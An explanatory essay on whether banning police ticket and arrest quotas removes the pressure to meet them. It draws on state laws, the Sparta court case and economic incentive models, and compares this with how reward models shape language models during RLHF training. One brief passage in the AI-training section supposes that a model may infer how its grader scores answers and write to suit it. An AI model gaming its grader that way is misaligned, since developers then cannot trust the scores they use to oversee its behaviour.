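# Does forbidding a target remove the pressure to meet it? Evidence from police quotas and AI training

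## What a target is and what can remain after it is forbidden

A police quota is a number of stops, tickets or arrests that an officer must reach in a set period. About half of US states forbid quotas, on the reasoning that an officer who is three tickets short will look for three drivers to ticket. Companies that train AI models score a model's outputs and adjust the model towards whatever scores well. When they do not want some behaviour, they often just leave it out of the score. In both cases, removing the explicit target may not remove the pressure to meet it.

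Ohio's ban took effect on 30 September 2025. The Ohio Revised Code's *Prohibition against arrest and citation quotas* (2025) bars police agencies from using a quota to evaluate, pay, promote or discipline an officer, and from suggesting that they expect an officer to meet one. It still lets agencies collect each officer's count of arrests and tickets to check that officers are meeting their legal obligations, and assess an officer's share of arrests and tickets. A sergeant who used to ask for fifteen tickets a month may no longer do so, but can still see how many each officer writes.

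Leonard Mazzola, a former patrolman in Independence, Ohio, told legislators that the state's quotas were largely unwritten. In testimony that WOSU's *Ohio ends ticket quotas within police departments* (2025) reported, he described agencies that used ticket production to decide who got overtime, preferred shifts and places on particular units, and sometimes who kept a job. Ohio's ban may not cover all of this, because the statute defines a quota as a finite number, and an agency can give the good shifts to whoever writes the most tickets without setting a number.

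### Metric, target and consequence

The word "quota" combines a metric, a target and a consequence, which do not always occur together. A metric is a quantity that someone records, such as tickets per officer per month. A target is a level or direction of that metric that someone tells an officer to aim for, such as fifteen a month or just "more". A consequence is what follows from the metric, which for an officer means pay, promotion, discipline or standing among colleagues. Optimization pressure is the tendency of a process to make a behaviour more frequent because the behaviour, or something that goes with it, has better consequences. A metric and a consequence are enough to produce this pressure without a target, although a target makes it easier to see and to prove in court.

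An officer's daily log from Conway, Arkansas, is close to a metric with no target or consequence attached. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) reproduces the log of an Officer Jones, who made seventeen traffic stops that ended in eleven warnings and six tickets. The log doesn't show whether that was a good day's work, because nobody knows how many drivers in Conway were breaking the law that day. So the department compares officers with one another. It weights each kind of activity, adds the calls for service that the officer answered during the month, divides by hours worked and grades the result. A score below 0.50 is substandard, and one above 1.0 is outstanding. These grades set a target, although nobody has asked Jones for a particular number of tickets, and they carry a consequence because the department evaluates officers on the ratio.

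A ban can forbid the target, the count or the consequences and leave the other two in place. If it forbids only the target, the sergeant stops naming a number, but the department keeps counting and keeps using the count in promotions. New York's revised law of 2010 dealt largely with consequences, forbidding departments to penalise or threaten an officer for failing to meet a quota. Ohio's law covers the target and consequences that depend on a quota, but it is arguable whether it also covers consequences that depend on the count alone.

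Removing the metric is harder, because a ticket is a legal document with an officer's name on it, so an officer's tickets can always be counted. Edwards and Rushin recommend the milder step of forbidding departments to publish officers' productivity figures internally. Police chiefs have a reasonable objection to going much further. McDowell News' *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas* carried a statement in which the Central Ohio Chiefs Association warned that if an officer made no arrests all year, a supervisor who raised the matter could be accused of imposing a quota. Kevin Miller, a state representative and former trooper who backed the law, answered that departments can still hold such an officer to account. The disagreement is about the metric. Supervisors want the count so they can find idle officers, but other officers can infer from it how low a count would make them look idle.

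### Police quotas and how common they are

Ossei-Owusu (2021), in *Police Quotas*, defines a quota as any formal or informal measure that requires officers to produce a set number of citations or arrests. Edwards and Rushin list the four features that this definition combines: some degree of formality, a number, a requirement to reach it, and a possible penalty for falling short. The number and the requirement together make a target, and the penalty is a consequence. The list omits rewards, such as the overtime and shift picks in Mazzola's testimony. An officer who is never penalized but never gets the overtime is also under pressure, so "consequence" here covers both penalties and rewards.

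Police targets vary in formality, from a number in a department's written order to an unwritten rule. WUTC (2015) described an unwritten rule that the New York officer Adhyl Polanco encountered, known as "20 and one", which meant twenty tickets and one arrest a month. Polanco began secretly recording conversations inside the precinct house in 2008 to prove that the rule existed. In January 2015 the police commissioner, William Bratton, told reporters that the department had no specific target number. The two accounts are years apart and need not contradict each other, but they show that when a quota is informal, a department's leaders have no written order to disown.

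Edwards and Rushin counted at least 22 states with some kind of ban on police quotas by 2024. Later counts are higher. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, found 25 as of 2025, plus one state whose ban covers only a state agency. WOSU cited a Brennan Center count of at least 26 states besides Ohio.

The usual figures on how common quotas are come from a national survey of police officers that Pew Research Center (2017) conducted between May and August 2016. Only 3% of officers said their unit formally expected them to meet a predetermined number of tickets, arrests, citations or summonses. Another 34% said the expectation was informal, and 63% said there was none. So about 37% reported some kind of quota, and for more than nine in ten of them it was informal.

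Among rank-and-file officers, 36% reported an informal expectation, compared with 29% of sergeants and 23% of administrators. Administrators may not know what sergeants say at roll call, or may not want to tell a pollster. Alternatively, some officers may interpret a remark as a quota when nobody meant it as one. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the difference may not matter much to the officer at the roadside. We also cannot use the national figures to judge whether bans work, because they combine officers from states with and without bans.

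### Four results of a ban

If a state forbids ticket quotas, the ban may remove the pressure to meet them in a given department. The sergeant stops asking for fifteen tickets, and the lieutenant who chooses officers for the motorcycle unit stops looking at ticket counts. An officer who finds a driver with a dead brake light on a slow night can then choose between a ticket and a warning on the merits. Jillian Snider, who joined the New York police more than twenty years ago, told McDowell News that quotas could determine whether a low-level offence led to a stern warning or an arrest, particularly in the quiet winter months.

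The pressure may also continue without a stated target. Edwards and Rushin recount that after New York's 2010 law, police headquarters told supervisors to avoid specific numerical objectives but still asked them to evaluate officers on summonses, stops and arrests, and to discipline those whose numbers were unreasonably low. The department called these "performance goals". In 2013 a federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, found it difficult to see how they differed from quotas. Snider's younger brother, a new officer in Westchester County, faces milder pressure. Snider said his agency sets no specific targets but suggests what a reasonable month looks like.

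The pressure may instead move to another metric, which is called displacement. Illinois forbids citation quotas. Patrick Sheehan, a state representative who has worked as a law enforcement officer, told McDowell News that departments there get round the law by pressing officers for a certain number of "contacts", meaning stops that need not end in a ticket but still delay the driver.

Finally, there may have been no pressure to begin with. This would be true for the 63% in Pew's survey if their answers are right and nothing subtler was at work. It would also be true in a department that asks for five tickets a month from officers who would write twenty anyway. The department has a metric, a target and perhaps a penalty, but they don't change how many tickets the officers write.

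Each result predicts something different about the recorded number and about the behaviour behind it.

| Result of the ban | Recorded number of tickets | What officers do on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure removed | Falls if the quota was producing surplus tickets; may hold steady if officers turn to more serious violations | Fewer stops and tickets without a good reason |
| Pressure continues unstated | Little change | Little change |
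| Pressure moves to another metric | Falls or holds steady, while another count rises | As much enforcement, in a different form |
| No pressure to begin with | No change | No change |

The top row is hard to interpret because a successful ban may not lower the ticket count. Edwards and Rushin point out that the effect depends on what the quota was doing. On their "excessive policing hypothesis", quotas add stops and tickets that public safety does not justify, so a ban that works should reduce the total. On their "low value policing hypothesis", quotas pull officers towards easy and trivial violations, and a ban that works lets them spend the same effort on something better. The total might then stay the same, and the improvement would appear elsewhere, for instance in how often an officer's search turns up contraband.

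A flat ticket count is consistent with every row of the table, so it doesn't show that the ban failed. A falling count doesn't prove success either, because displacement can produce one. To tell the rows apart, we also need to know whether another count rose, whether the stops got better, or who is getting the overtime.

A real case can fit more than one category. Maryland forbids arrest and citation quotas, but a commander at one state police barrack bought a box of candy bars as an incentive for troopers to make more traffic stops. Nobody seems to have named a number, so the pressure was unstated. It had also moved to stops, which Maryland's definition of a quota leaves out. A spokesperson said that the commander had acted without approval and that the candy was gone.

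### How a reward trains a model

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, based on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers use the word *policy* for the rule by which a model chooses its outputs, a sense unrelated to police department policies. The model first learns to predict large amounts of existing text. Developers then usually train it further with a *reward*, a score for each output.

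That further training is called reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly, so that answers that scored better than the others become more likely and answers that scored worse become less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times with different prompts.

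Where does the score come from? If the task is a sum or a computer program, another program can check the answer. No program can check whether a reply to a worried parent was helpful, so developers turn to human judgement, and since people cannot read millions of replies they train a substitute. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to assign each answer a number *r* such that differences in *r* predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is

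P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Once the reward model predicts the raters' choices well enough, it replaces them and scores whatever the first model writes. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers use AI judges for part of the rating. Many also subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves far from its *base policy*, the rule it followed before this training began.

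In these terms, the reward is a metric, and the change to the parameters is its consequence. The target is harder to identify. A developer may describe good answers in the raters' guidelines or the scoring code, and removing a behaviour from that description is the closest equivalent in AI training to banning a quota. But the score applies to the whole answer, so the update makes all of it more likely, including features that no guideline mentions. How much the update favours one of those features depends on how closely the feature correlates with high scores.

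Suppose a developer deletes a reward bonus for long answers. If nothing else in the reward goes with length, the pressure is gone, although a model that has already learned to write long answers will keep writing them until something pushes it towards shorter ones. If the raters tended to pick the longer of two answers, the reward model has learned that preference, and the pressure continues even though no code refers to length. The developer could also penalise word count, but the model may then drift towards something else that impressed the raters, such as headings or a confident tone. The bonus may never have had much effect if the base policy was long-winded from the start.

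Unlike a model in training, a police officer has to learn or guess what the department wants, perhaps from a hint or a posted ranking, and then decide whether to go along. The pressure can fail at either step. Officers miss hints, and some, like Polanco, understand them and start recording. A model does not have to know which behaviour is rewarded, or that there is a reward, because each training update directly changes the parameters that produce its behaviour.

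Not mentioning a target therefore removes some of its pressure in a police department, but none in AI training. Officers will not change how they work for a bonus they have not heard of, but a department that keeps and promotes the officers who write the most tickets will slowly fill up with them, whether or not any of them has guessed why. If a developer deletes every mention of a behaviour from the guidelines but keeps using the reward model trained on the old judgements, the scores and updates stay the same.

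The difference is not absolute, since a model may also infer how its grader scores answers and write to suit the grader, which is much closer to what the officer does. The difference also makes an AI developer's ban easier to check in one respect than a police department's, because the developer can rerun the reward model on any pair of answers and see which scores higher, while nobody can test a lieutenant's preferences that way.

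## How a number keeps its force when no target is stated

A lieutenant who never names a number can still influence how many tickets officers write, as long as they believe the lieutenant looks at the count when handing out shifts or promotions. An informal channel is an unwritten link like this one between a metric and its consequences. Economists have modelled such channels since the late 1970s, mostly for companies, because employees often work hard even when their contracts don't pay them for it. Four of these models cover most of what could keep ticket counts up after a quota ban.

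### Career concerns

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a manager whose contract doesn't tie pay to results at all. The employer pays in advance, so if the job lasted one period the manager would have no reason to work. But employers do not know how talented the manager is, and each period they see an output that mixes three things:

output = talent + effort + luck

Employers use past output to estimate a worker's talent and set the next wage by that estimate. More effort today therefore means higher pay later, even though no one has stated a target.

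One period's output matters less the more employers already know about a worker's talent. If *h* is the precision of their current estimate (the inverse of its variance) and *k* is the precision of one period's output as a sign of talent, the new output gets a weight of *k*/(*h* + *k*) and the old estimate gets the rest. Suppose a sergeant expects ten tickets a month from a new officer and trusts that guess as much as one month's count. If the officer writes sixteen, the sergeant's estimate rises to thirteen. After nine months, *h* is ten times *k*, and sixteen tickets would raise an estimate of ten only to about ten and a half. A rookie therefore has a much stronger reason to write tickets than a veteran whom everyone knows.

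Employers know that people work hard to look talented, so they subtract the effort they expect before estimating talent. A manager who works less than expected then looks less able than he is, so he has to keep up, and Holmstrom compares his position to a rat race. The same could happen in a police department where every rookie pads the ticket count before a probation review. The sergeant would come to expect padded counts, and a rookie who wrote only warranted tickets would look lazy. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the model and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

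This model has no target to remove. A ban on targets would end the pressure only if officers had no career reason to care about the count. That might be true of officers who are close to retirement or whose abilities are already well known. It would also be true if those who decide promotions never saw the count or did not think it reflected ability.

### Promises that no court would enforce

Mazzola's account of Ohio departments, where ticket production decided who got overtime, describes an unwritten bargain. Why would an officer trust it? Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied a firm that promises a bonus for good work, where only the firm's own judgement settles whether the work was good. The firm can always call the work poor and keep the money. Workers believe the promise only if the firm would lose more by breaking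 it than it would save. If *V*(*b*) is the profit the firm expects per period from a relationship with an unwritten bonus *b*, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, the promise is credible when

*V*(*b*)/*r* ≥ *b*

The left side is the present value of future cooperation, and the right side is what the firm saves by cheating today. In the paper's numerical example, a bonus of 1 would produce the ideal amount of effort. A firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the full bonus. At 7% the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10% workers have no reason to believe the firm will pay any bonus.

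A sergeant's promise is probably easier to believe than a firm's. Overtime and day shifts have to go to somebody, so the sergeant gives up little by assigning them to the officers who write the most tickets. The bargain would stop working if sergeants changed every few months or if shifts went by seniority.

The model also shows how banning a formal reward can strengthen an informal one. A firm that breaks an unwritten promise loses its workers' trust, but it can still use a formal contract that pays for whatever it can measure. If that contract works well, the firm loses little by breaking its word, so workers don't believe its promises. Banning the formal contract gives the firm more to lose, which makes the promises credible. Suppose the discount rate is 8% and the measure is fairly accurate (a variance of 0.5 in the paper's formulas). With the formal contract, effort averages about 67%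 of the ideal, and no unwritten bonus is credible. Without it, an unwritten bonus of about 0.69 becomes credible and effort is about 69% of the ideal, so the ban barely changes effort.

Banning the formal bonus may still have improved the work, because that bonus rewarded a proxy for the worker's real contribution and the unwritten one rewards the contribution itself. In other cases, a ban would weaken the unwritten bonus. Even if the measure is so distorted that a formal contract would lose money on its own, a small formal bonus may raise the value of the relationship and make a larger unwritten bonus credible. Baker and colleagues see this at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, where about half of a worker's pay came from piece rates and the other half from a year-end bonus that depended on the supervisor's judgement.

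In a second version of the model, everyone knows what the firm measures, but the firm deliberately leaves the reward vague, much like a police department that counts tickets but won't say what a high count earns. The firm has a good reason to be vague, because a boss who sees that the count was misleading can then adjust the reward. For example, a sergeant might give little credit for twenty tickets written beside one badly placed stop sign. But an officer who hears only that the department "looks at" tickets can't tell whether the sergeant makes such adjustments.

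In these models, a ban on stated targets removes the pressure if the unwritten promise was never credible, or was credible only because of the formal reward.

### Ranking officers against one another

A posted ranking doesn't contain a target, because the count that wins depends on what everyone else does. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how hard people compete under such a scheme. Two equally able workers compete for a winner's prize *W*₁ and a loser's prize *W*₂, both fixed in advance. The output of each is effort plus luck (by effort the paper means investment in skill), and the size of the win does not matter. Each worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals

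(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

where *g*(0) is the amount by which one more unit of output raises the chance of winning when the two are level. If the firm raises both prizes equally, effort doesn't change. Only the gap between them matters.

Suppose two officers are tied, and luck typically moves each one's monthly count by about three tickets (one standard deviation). One more ticket then raises an officer's chance of finishing first by about 9 percentage points. If the winner gets $500 more in overtime, that ticket is worth about $47. If one officer is already ten tickets ahead, another ticket is worth only about $3 to either of them. So a ranking puts the most pressure on people who are closely matched. Conway, whose monthly ratios already compared officers with one another, kept the contest close by comparing only those with similar duties.

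Lazear and Rosen also found that trying to beat a fixed standard gives the same incentive as trying to beat a rival, provided that the firm sets the prizes accordingly. A department could therefore replace a quota of fifteen with a posted ranking of officers and keep the same pressure. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* showed that rankings work better than individual contracts when shocks shared by all the workers are large enough, and worse when there are none. A week of snow, for example, may put a quota of fifteen out of reach, but it lowers everyone's count and leaves the contest as close as before.

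Police departments use rankings. The department in Rockford, Michigan, displayed traffic-stop statistics in the station hallway. A federal judge also found potentially persuasive evidence that it had a quota of two stops per ten-hour shift. Edwards and Rushin report complaints from officers elsewhere in Michigan that departments get around the state's quota ban by giving prizes to whoever writes the most tickets. They also cite the legal scholar Nathaniel Bronstein, who argued that New York's police had stopped using quotas and instead publicized each officer's productivity within the department, and that this put officers under constant pressure to do more.

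Removing a target doesn't change the gap between the prizes. The pressure from a ranking goes away if first and last place lead to the same pay, shifts and standing among colleagues, or if nobody can see how officers compare. It would also go away if the officers agreed to keep their counts low. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't collude, but officers who work together might.

### Work that nobody counts

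Counting an officer's tickets can also affect the officer's other work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker willingly does a certain amount without any incentive, and the personal burden of working depends only on the total attention given to all the tasks. Such a worker puts each extra hour into whichever task is rewarded most. If tickets earn credit and follow-up visits to burglary victims earn none, the officer in the model spends all the time on tickets. To keep both tasks going, the department would have to reward them equally per hour. Nobody can measure a good visit, so the department can't reward visits and therefore must not reward tickets either.

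So a flat wage can be the best contract even when one task is perfectly measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays can make the owner miserable. To earn the bonus, the builder would skimp on whatever the owner couldn't check.

The model is extreme because it assumes a worker who doesn't care which task he neglects, and real officers often do care. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that a firm may benefit from appointing a manager who is biased towards the badly measured activity, because it can then offer stronger incentives on the well-measured one without distorting how the manager divides resources. By the same reasoning, an officer who cares about burglary victims will keep visiting them under a ticket incentive that would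 make a less interested colleague stop. The same ranking could therefore do much more damage in one squad than in another.

A ban that ends the reward for tickets will return officers' attention to uncounted work only if no other counted task is still rewarded. If the department keeps rewarding stops or arrests, officers will shift their effort to those instead, and burglary victims will be no better off.

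### A quota of 25, a quota of 5 and a ranking

So far, a ban on targets has at worst left the pressure unchanged, but it might also increase it. Edwards and Rushin imagine a Pleasanton Police Department with 100 officers, who average about ten tickets a month. The most active quarter write around twenty each, and the least active quarter write fewer than two. If the least active quarter write one each, the middle fifty officers must average 9.5 to bring the department's total to 1,000.

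Nearly every officer writes fewer than 25 tickets, so a quota of 25 pushes nearly all of them to write more. A quota of 5 directly affects only the bottom quarter, who have to write four more tickets each, or 100 in all. But the most active officers can infer from it that management would be satisfied with five. Edwards and Rushin suggest that these officers may see little reason to go on once they have met the quota. They call this an anchoring effect. If each officer in the top quarter writes four fewer tickets, the total stays the same, and if they cut back further, it falls.

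| Arrangement | Bottom 25 officers, each | Middle 50, each | Top 25, each | Department total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 1 | 9.5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Quota of 25, everyone complies | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Quota of 5, only the bottom quarter responds | 5 | 9.5 | 20 | 1,100 |
| Quota of 5, the top quarter eases off to 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 10 | 850 |
| Posted ranking, no quota | 5 | 9.5 | 24 | 1,200 |

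The last row assumes that officers at the bottom write more to avoid coming last and that officers at the top, where the contests are closest, compete for first place. A ranking sets no count at which an officer has done enough. If Pleasanton abolishes a quota of 5 that had been holding the top quarter back to 10, the total rises from 850 to 1,000 with nothing in its place, or to 1,200 if the sergeant posts a ranking. The ban would have removed a ceiling that nobody had intended to set, but somebody who saw only the totals might conclude that it had made officers more aggressive.

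Edwards and Rushin compare this to companies that offer unlimited paid leave. Employees at these companies sometimes take less time off than people with a fixed allowance, because nobody has told them how much is acceptable.

Anchoring is still a hypothesis. It requires that the quota is low, that active officers slow down once they meet it, and that after the quota ends they have a reason to speed up, or at least no reason to hold back. Edwards and Rushin could not test it because their traffic-stop data did not reliably identify individual officers. They also do not use it to defend quotas, since an officer who is short of even a modest number may make an unlawful stop to reach it.

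### Reasons to expect weaker pressure

None of these models implies that an unwritten expectation is as strong as a written one. In Baker and colleagues' model, workers stop believing the promise of an unwritten bonus once it gets too large, but a court will enforce a formal bonus of any size. Officers can easily miss a hint or attribute it to the sergeant's mood. Hints alone also seem unlikely to get all 100 Pleasanton officers to write 25 tickets a month, though a written order with a penalty might. A ban that turns a high quota into a vague expectation could well reduce pointless stops, even if some pressure remains.

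New Jersey's police chiefs, like Ohio's, have argued that supervisors need the count to evaluate officers who perform poorly. Sergeants who cannot use any count have to rely on their impressions, and Edwards and Rushin note that uniform measures can protect officers from a supervisor's prejudice.

I agree with the chiefs that a department should measure work rather than rely on impressions, but tickets are a poor measure of it. An officer who wrote one ticket last month may have slept in the car or spent every shift on domestic calls. Conway's log also records miles driven, calls answered and hours in court, which would distinguish the two cases. These counts can also create pressure if the department rewards them, and miles are easy to add, but driving extra miles doesn't involve stopping anyone.

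### A checklist of routes

Anyone who has to judge whether a ban removed the pressure can start by following the count from the officer to whoever uses it.

- **Who sees the number?** A sergeant, a promotion board and the officer's colleagues each open a different route. If the count hangs in the hallway, everyone in the building can use it.
- **What can those people decide?** Pay and promotion are the obvious answers, but New Jersey officers complained that their departments tied even preferred vacation and meal times to ticket and arrest figures. Find out how long the person deciding will stay in the post, because a sergeant who is about to leave can't promise much.
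- **What else earns credit?** If stops or arrests still do, expect officers to move towards those before they move towards work that nobody counts.
- **Is any number enough?** A low quota has a point at which an officer can stop. If a ranking replaced it, look at the most active officers separately, since the total can hide what they did.
- **Does the person being judged know?** All four models assume people who foresee what a number will bring them, so a count that officers don't know about can work only through who gets promoted. For an AI model's reward this question drops out and the first two matter more: which features of an answer affect the score, and how far the score moves the parameters.

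## Reading what a quota ban prohibits and what it permits

A quota ban may close some of these routes and leave others open, depending on which metrics it covers, which uses of them it forbids, what it exempts and who enforces it.

A quota ban prohibits quotas only for the activities it covers. Tennessee's ban covers traffic tickets ("citations" in the statutes), so a sergeant there can still demand ten arrests a month. In Arkansas, which bans arrest quotas, a sergeant can demand ten tickets a month instead.

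Single words matter most in the list of forbidden uses. Tennessee forbids a department to evaluate, promote, pay or discipline an officer "solely" by a set number of tickets. A department that grades officers on both punctuality and writing fifteen tickets a month has arguably complied. It would not comply in New York, where Section 215-a of the Labor Law, *Discrimination against employees for failure to meet certain ticket quotas*, covers any penalty based "in whole or in part" on a missed quota, and threats made "expressly or impliedly". The penalties include a schedule change, a bad evaluation and the loss of overtime or a promotion. But the same section defines a quota as a specific number of tickets, arrests or stops, so an officer who loses overtime for "low activity" has to show that the phrase referred to a specific number.

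A stricter rule on quotas can place fewer limits on how departments evaluate officers. Edwards and Rushin recount that Michigan's 1988 law let departments consider ticket counts as long as they gave them no more weight than any other factor. In 2010 the state replaced this with a rule against requiring a "predetermined or specified" number of tickets. The new rule is clearer, but the text Edwards and Rushin quote doesn't limit how much weight departments can give ticket counts.

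Exemptions can allow quotas that a ban would otherwise prohibit. Illinois's ban doesn't apply to the conditions of state and federal traffic grants. In Windsor, Virginia, a town that received federal traffic grants, the police chief emailed officers that they had to write at least two tickets an hour on grant time. If an Illinois grant came with a condition like that, the ban wouldn't prohibit it. Illinois also used to exempt cities that had their own inspector general and police review authority, until the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 100-1001* (2018) removed that exemption.

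The table compares seven states and shows New Jersey before and after it amended its law in 2021. The newer New Jersey rule comes from the senate-approved bill that Land Line's *Eight states taking steps to end ticket quotas* (2021) described that March. Edwards and Rushin found that most of these laws seem to leave enforcement to officers and their unions.

| Law | Metrics covered | Uses forbidden | Uses allowed or exempted | Who enforces it |
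|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2010 | Traffic tickets | Evaluating, promoting, paying or disciplining "solely" by a set number | Tickets as one part of a performance standard | Prosecutors, since 2020 |
| Rhode Island, 2010 | Traffic and parking tickets, arrests, investigative stops | Requiring an officer to meet a quota | Counts in an evaluation, if they are not the "exclusive" means | Officers and unions |
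| Michigan, 2010 | Tickets, including parking | Requiring a "predetermined or specified" number | Uses that set no number | Officers and unions |
| New York, 2010, later amended | Tickets, arrests, stops | Penalizing or threatening an officer over a missed quota, even by implication | Uses that involve no specific number | The penalized officer, through a grievance |
| Illinois, 2015 | Tickets | Requiring a number; comparing officers' ticket counts; giving points for tickets | Other "points of contact", such as stops, arrests and written warnings; grant conditions | Officers and unions |
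| New Jersey, before 2021 | Arrests, tickets | Setting a quota; using counts as the "sole" factor in an evaluation | Counts as one factor among several | Officers and unions |
| New Jersey, 2021 bill | Arrests, tickets | Setting a quota; using counts as a factor in an overall evaluation; posting them to create competition | Other measures of work | Officers and unions |
| Ohio, 2025 | Arrests, tickets | Basing evaluation, pay, promotion, transfer, discipline or rewards on a quota; suggesting that an officer should meet one | Counts used to check legal obligations; an officer's proportion of arrests and tickets | Attorney general |

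### The Conway score under each law

Conway's monthly score is a useful test because it includes tickets without requiring any particular number of them. Edwards and Rushin describe it as weighted, but the formula that Lieutenant Roy Herndon of the Conway police published in the FBI's *2005 Law Enforcement Bulletins* (2005) is a plain sum:

score = (enforcement activities + calls for service) / hours worked

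Arrests, tickets and warnings each count as one enforcement activity. In Herndon's example, a shift recorded 354 enforcement activities and 666 calls in 1,430 hours, a combined rate of about 0.71 per hour. Conway grades that as above average and anything below 0.50 as substandard.

An officer could earn even an above-average grade under this system without writing a ticket. Dispatchers assign calls, so officers have little control over how many they answer. *Productivity Analysis For Basic Police Patrol Activities* (Herndon, 2004) puts calls in a "no control" category and tickets, warnings and arrests in a "total control" one. The shift in the example averaged 0.47 calls an hour. At that rate, an officer who worked 160 hours would answer about 75 calls and would need 80 activities in total to avoid a substandard grade, so six warnings would be enough. To reach the above-average band, which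 starts at 0.66 activities an hour, the officer would need about 31 enforcement activities, which could also all be warnings.

So the score rewards officers for stopping drivers but not for choosing a ticket over a warning. The pressure also depends on how busy the town is. If half as many calls came in, the same officer would need 43 enforcement activities to reach 0.50, even though the department had not changed the standard.

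Courts have rarely ruled on scores like this one, so we have to judge mostly from the wording of a state's law whether it would allow the score. Tennessee's law and New Jersey's old law would allow it because it counts other things besides tickets. Michigan's law would allow it because an officer can reach 0.50 without writing any tickets.

Rhode Island's law is less clear. It defines a quota as "any requirement regarding the number" of traffic stops, arrests or tickets, which might cover a rule that every officer must reach 0.50. But the state lets departments use these counts in an evaluation if they are not the only means of evaluating an officer, and Conway's score also includes calls. Rhode Island would probably allow the score as one part of an appraisal, which is how Herndon describes it.

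New York and Ohio would probably allow it as well, since both define a quota as a number of particular police actions and the score doesn't set one. Each of Ohio's prohibitions depends on a quota, although a lawyer might argue that the state's list of permitted uses of the counts rules out all others. But a supervisor could easily turn the score into a quota. Suppose an officer has worked 160 hours and stands at 0.45, which is eight activities short. A New York sergeant who threatened to withhold overtime unless the officer wrote eight tickets by Friday would break the law. An Ohio sergeant would break the law even without the threat, because the Ohio Revised Code forbids suggesting that an officer is expected to meet a quota.

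Only Illinois's law and New Jersey's new rule would forbid the score in its current form. The department would have to remove tickets from the score in Illinois, and both tickets and arrests in New Jersey. It could keep counting warnings and calls in both states.

Illinois also forbids comparing one officer's ticket count with another's. Herndon wrote that Conway's supervisors compare officers only with the shift average and never with one another. That may not be a real difference, since the average is calculated from their colleagues' counts. A later bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4976*, would have barred comparisons with an average as well.

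Six of the eight versions would probably let a department keep grading officers partly on tickets and arrests. This may be one reason Edwards and Rushin found little drop in enforcement after such laws.

### The Sparta case

Sparta, Illinois, introduced a points system for its roughly eight patrol officers in January 2013, two years before the state's ban took effect. Day-shift officers had to earn 82 points a month and night-shift officers 65. A ticket earned two points and a warning, written or spoken, earned one. Officers also got two points for a case, as well as points for court time, training, drug task force work and other extra duties. A day off earned a day-shift officer five points, so nobody had to make up for taking leave.

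An officer who missed the minimum got a verbal warning and had to meet it for the next two months. Another miss led to more severe discipline. The city also ranked officers, giving officer of the month and officer of the year awards to whoever earned the most points above the minimum, so even an officer who had already reached 82 points had a reason to write another ticket.

A day-shift officer could reach the minimum with 41 tickets or 82 warnings, or without making any traffic stops. The city said the points differed because some tasks took longer than others. The officers' union objected that the policy favoured tickets over warnings, and asked a court to declare it unlawful.

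The Illinois Association of Chiefs of Police supported the city. It argued that departments across the state used points systems to hold officers accountable and that officers could often meet the minimum without writing a ticket. It also cited legislators who had assured colleagues that the ban would not affect such systems. Clark Baird Smith (2020), a law firm that helped the city with its appeal, wrote that numerous agencies had adopted these systems after the ban took effect, believing them lawful if officers could meet the requirements without writing tickets.

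Sparta's own records supported part of this defence. According to *Policemen's Benevolent Labor Committee v. The City of Sparta* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2019), Officer Steve Miles met the minimum every month in 2016 and earned most of his points from activities other than writing tickets. He once wrote no tickets from the end of May to the middle of July.

Illinois lets a city evaluate officers on "points of contact", meaning any quantifiable contact made in the course of their duties, including stops, arrests and written warnings. The dispute was over the last sentence of this definition, which excludes tickets. The trial judge thought the exclusion contradicted the rest of the definition, because he considered every ticket an arrest and the statute lets cities count arrests. He used the legislative debates to resolve the contradiction and ruled for the city. The appellate court reversed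 him in October 2019, reasoning that a ticket is a charging document, whereas an arrest is a physical seizure.

The city then argued that the last sentence only repeated the ban on requiring a set number of tickets in a set period. In *Policemen's Benevolent Labor Committee v. City of Sparta* (2020), all seven justices of the Illinois Supreme Court rejected this reading because it would leave the last sentence with no effect. They read the sentence as a way to stop cities from setting ticket quotas indirectly through points. Because the wording was plain, they would not consider the legislative debates. They thought the chiefs' concerns were important but told the chiefs to take them to the legislature.

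The court did not rule that 82 points a month was a ticket quota. By the first appeal, the union had stopped arguing that the policy required any particular number of tickets. The ruling would therefore be little help to an officer in a state whose law has no sentence like the one in Illinois's. Edwards and Rushin note that other courts have let supervisors use stops, tickets or arrests as one part of a broader score, and cite a 1998 Pennsylvania decision.

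### What Sparta could still count

The Illinois Supreme Court let Sparta keep a points system as long as tickets earned no points. The city could still give points for warnings, arrests, cases and other contacts, and the ruling did not stop it from keeping the minimum of 82, the discipline or the awards. Points for shooting practice and days off are harder to defend, because neither involves contact with anyone.

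If Sparta only set the value of a ticket to zero, it might increase the number of stops. An officer who used to earn 30 points a month from 15 tickets would earn only 15 if those stops ended in warnings, and would have to stop another 15 drivers to make up the difference. The officer would also have a new reason to let a dangerous driver off with a warning, because a ticket would no longer earn any points.

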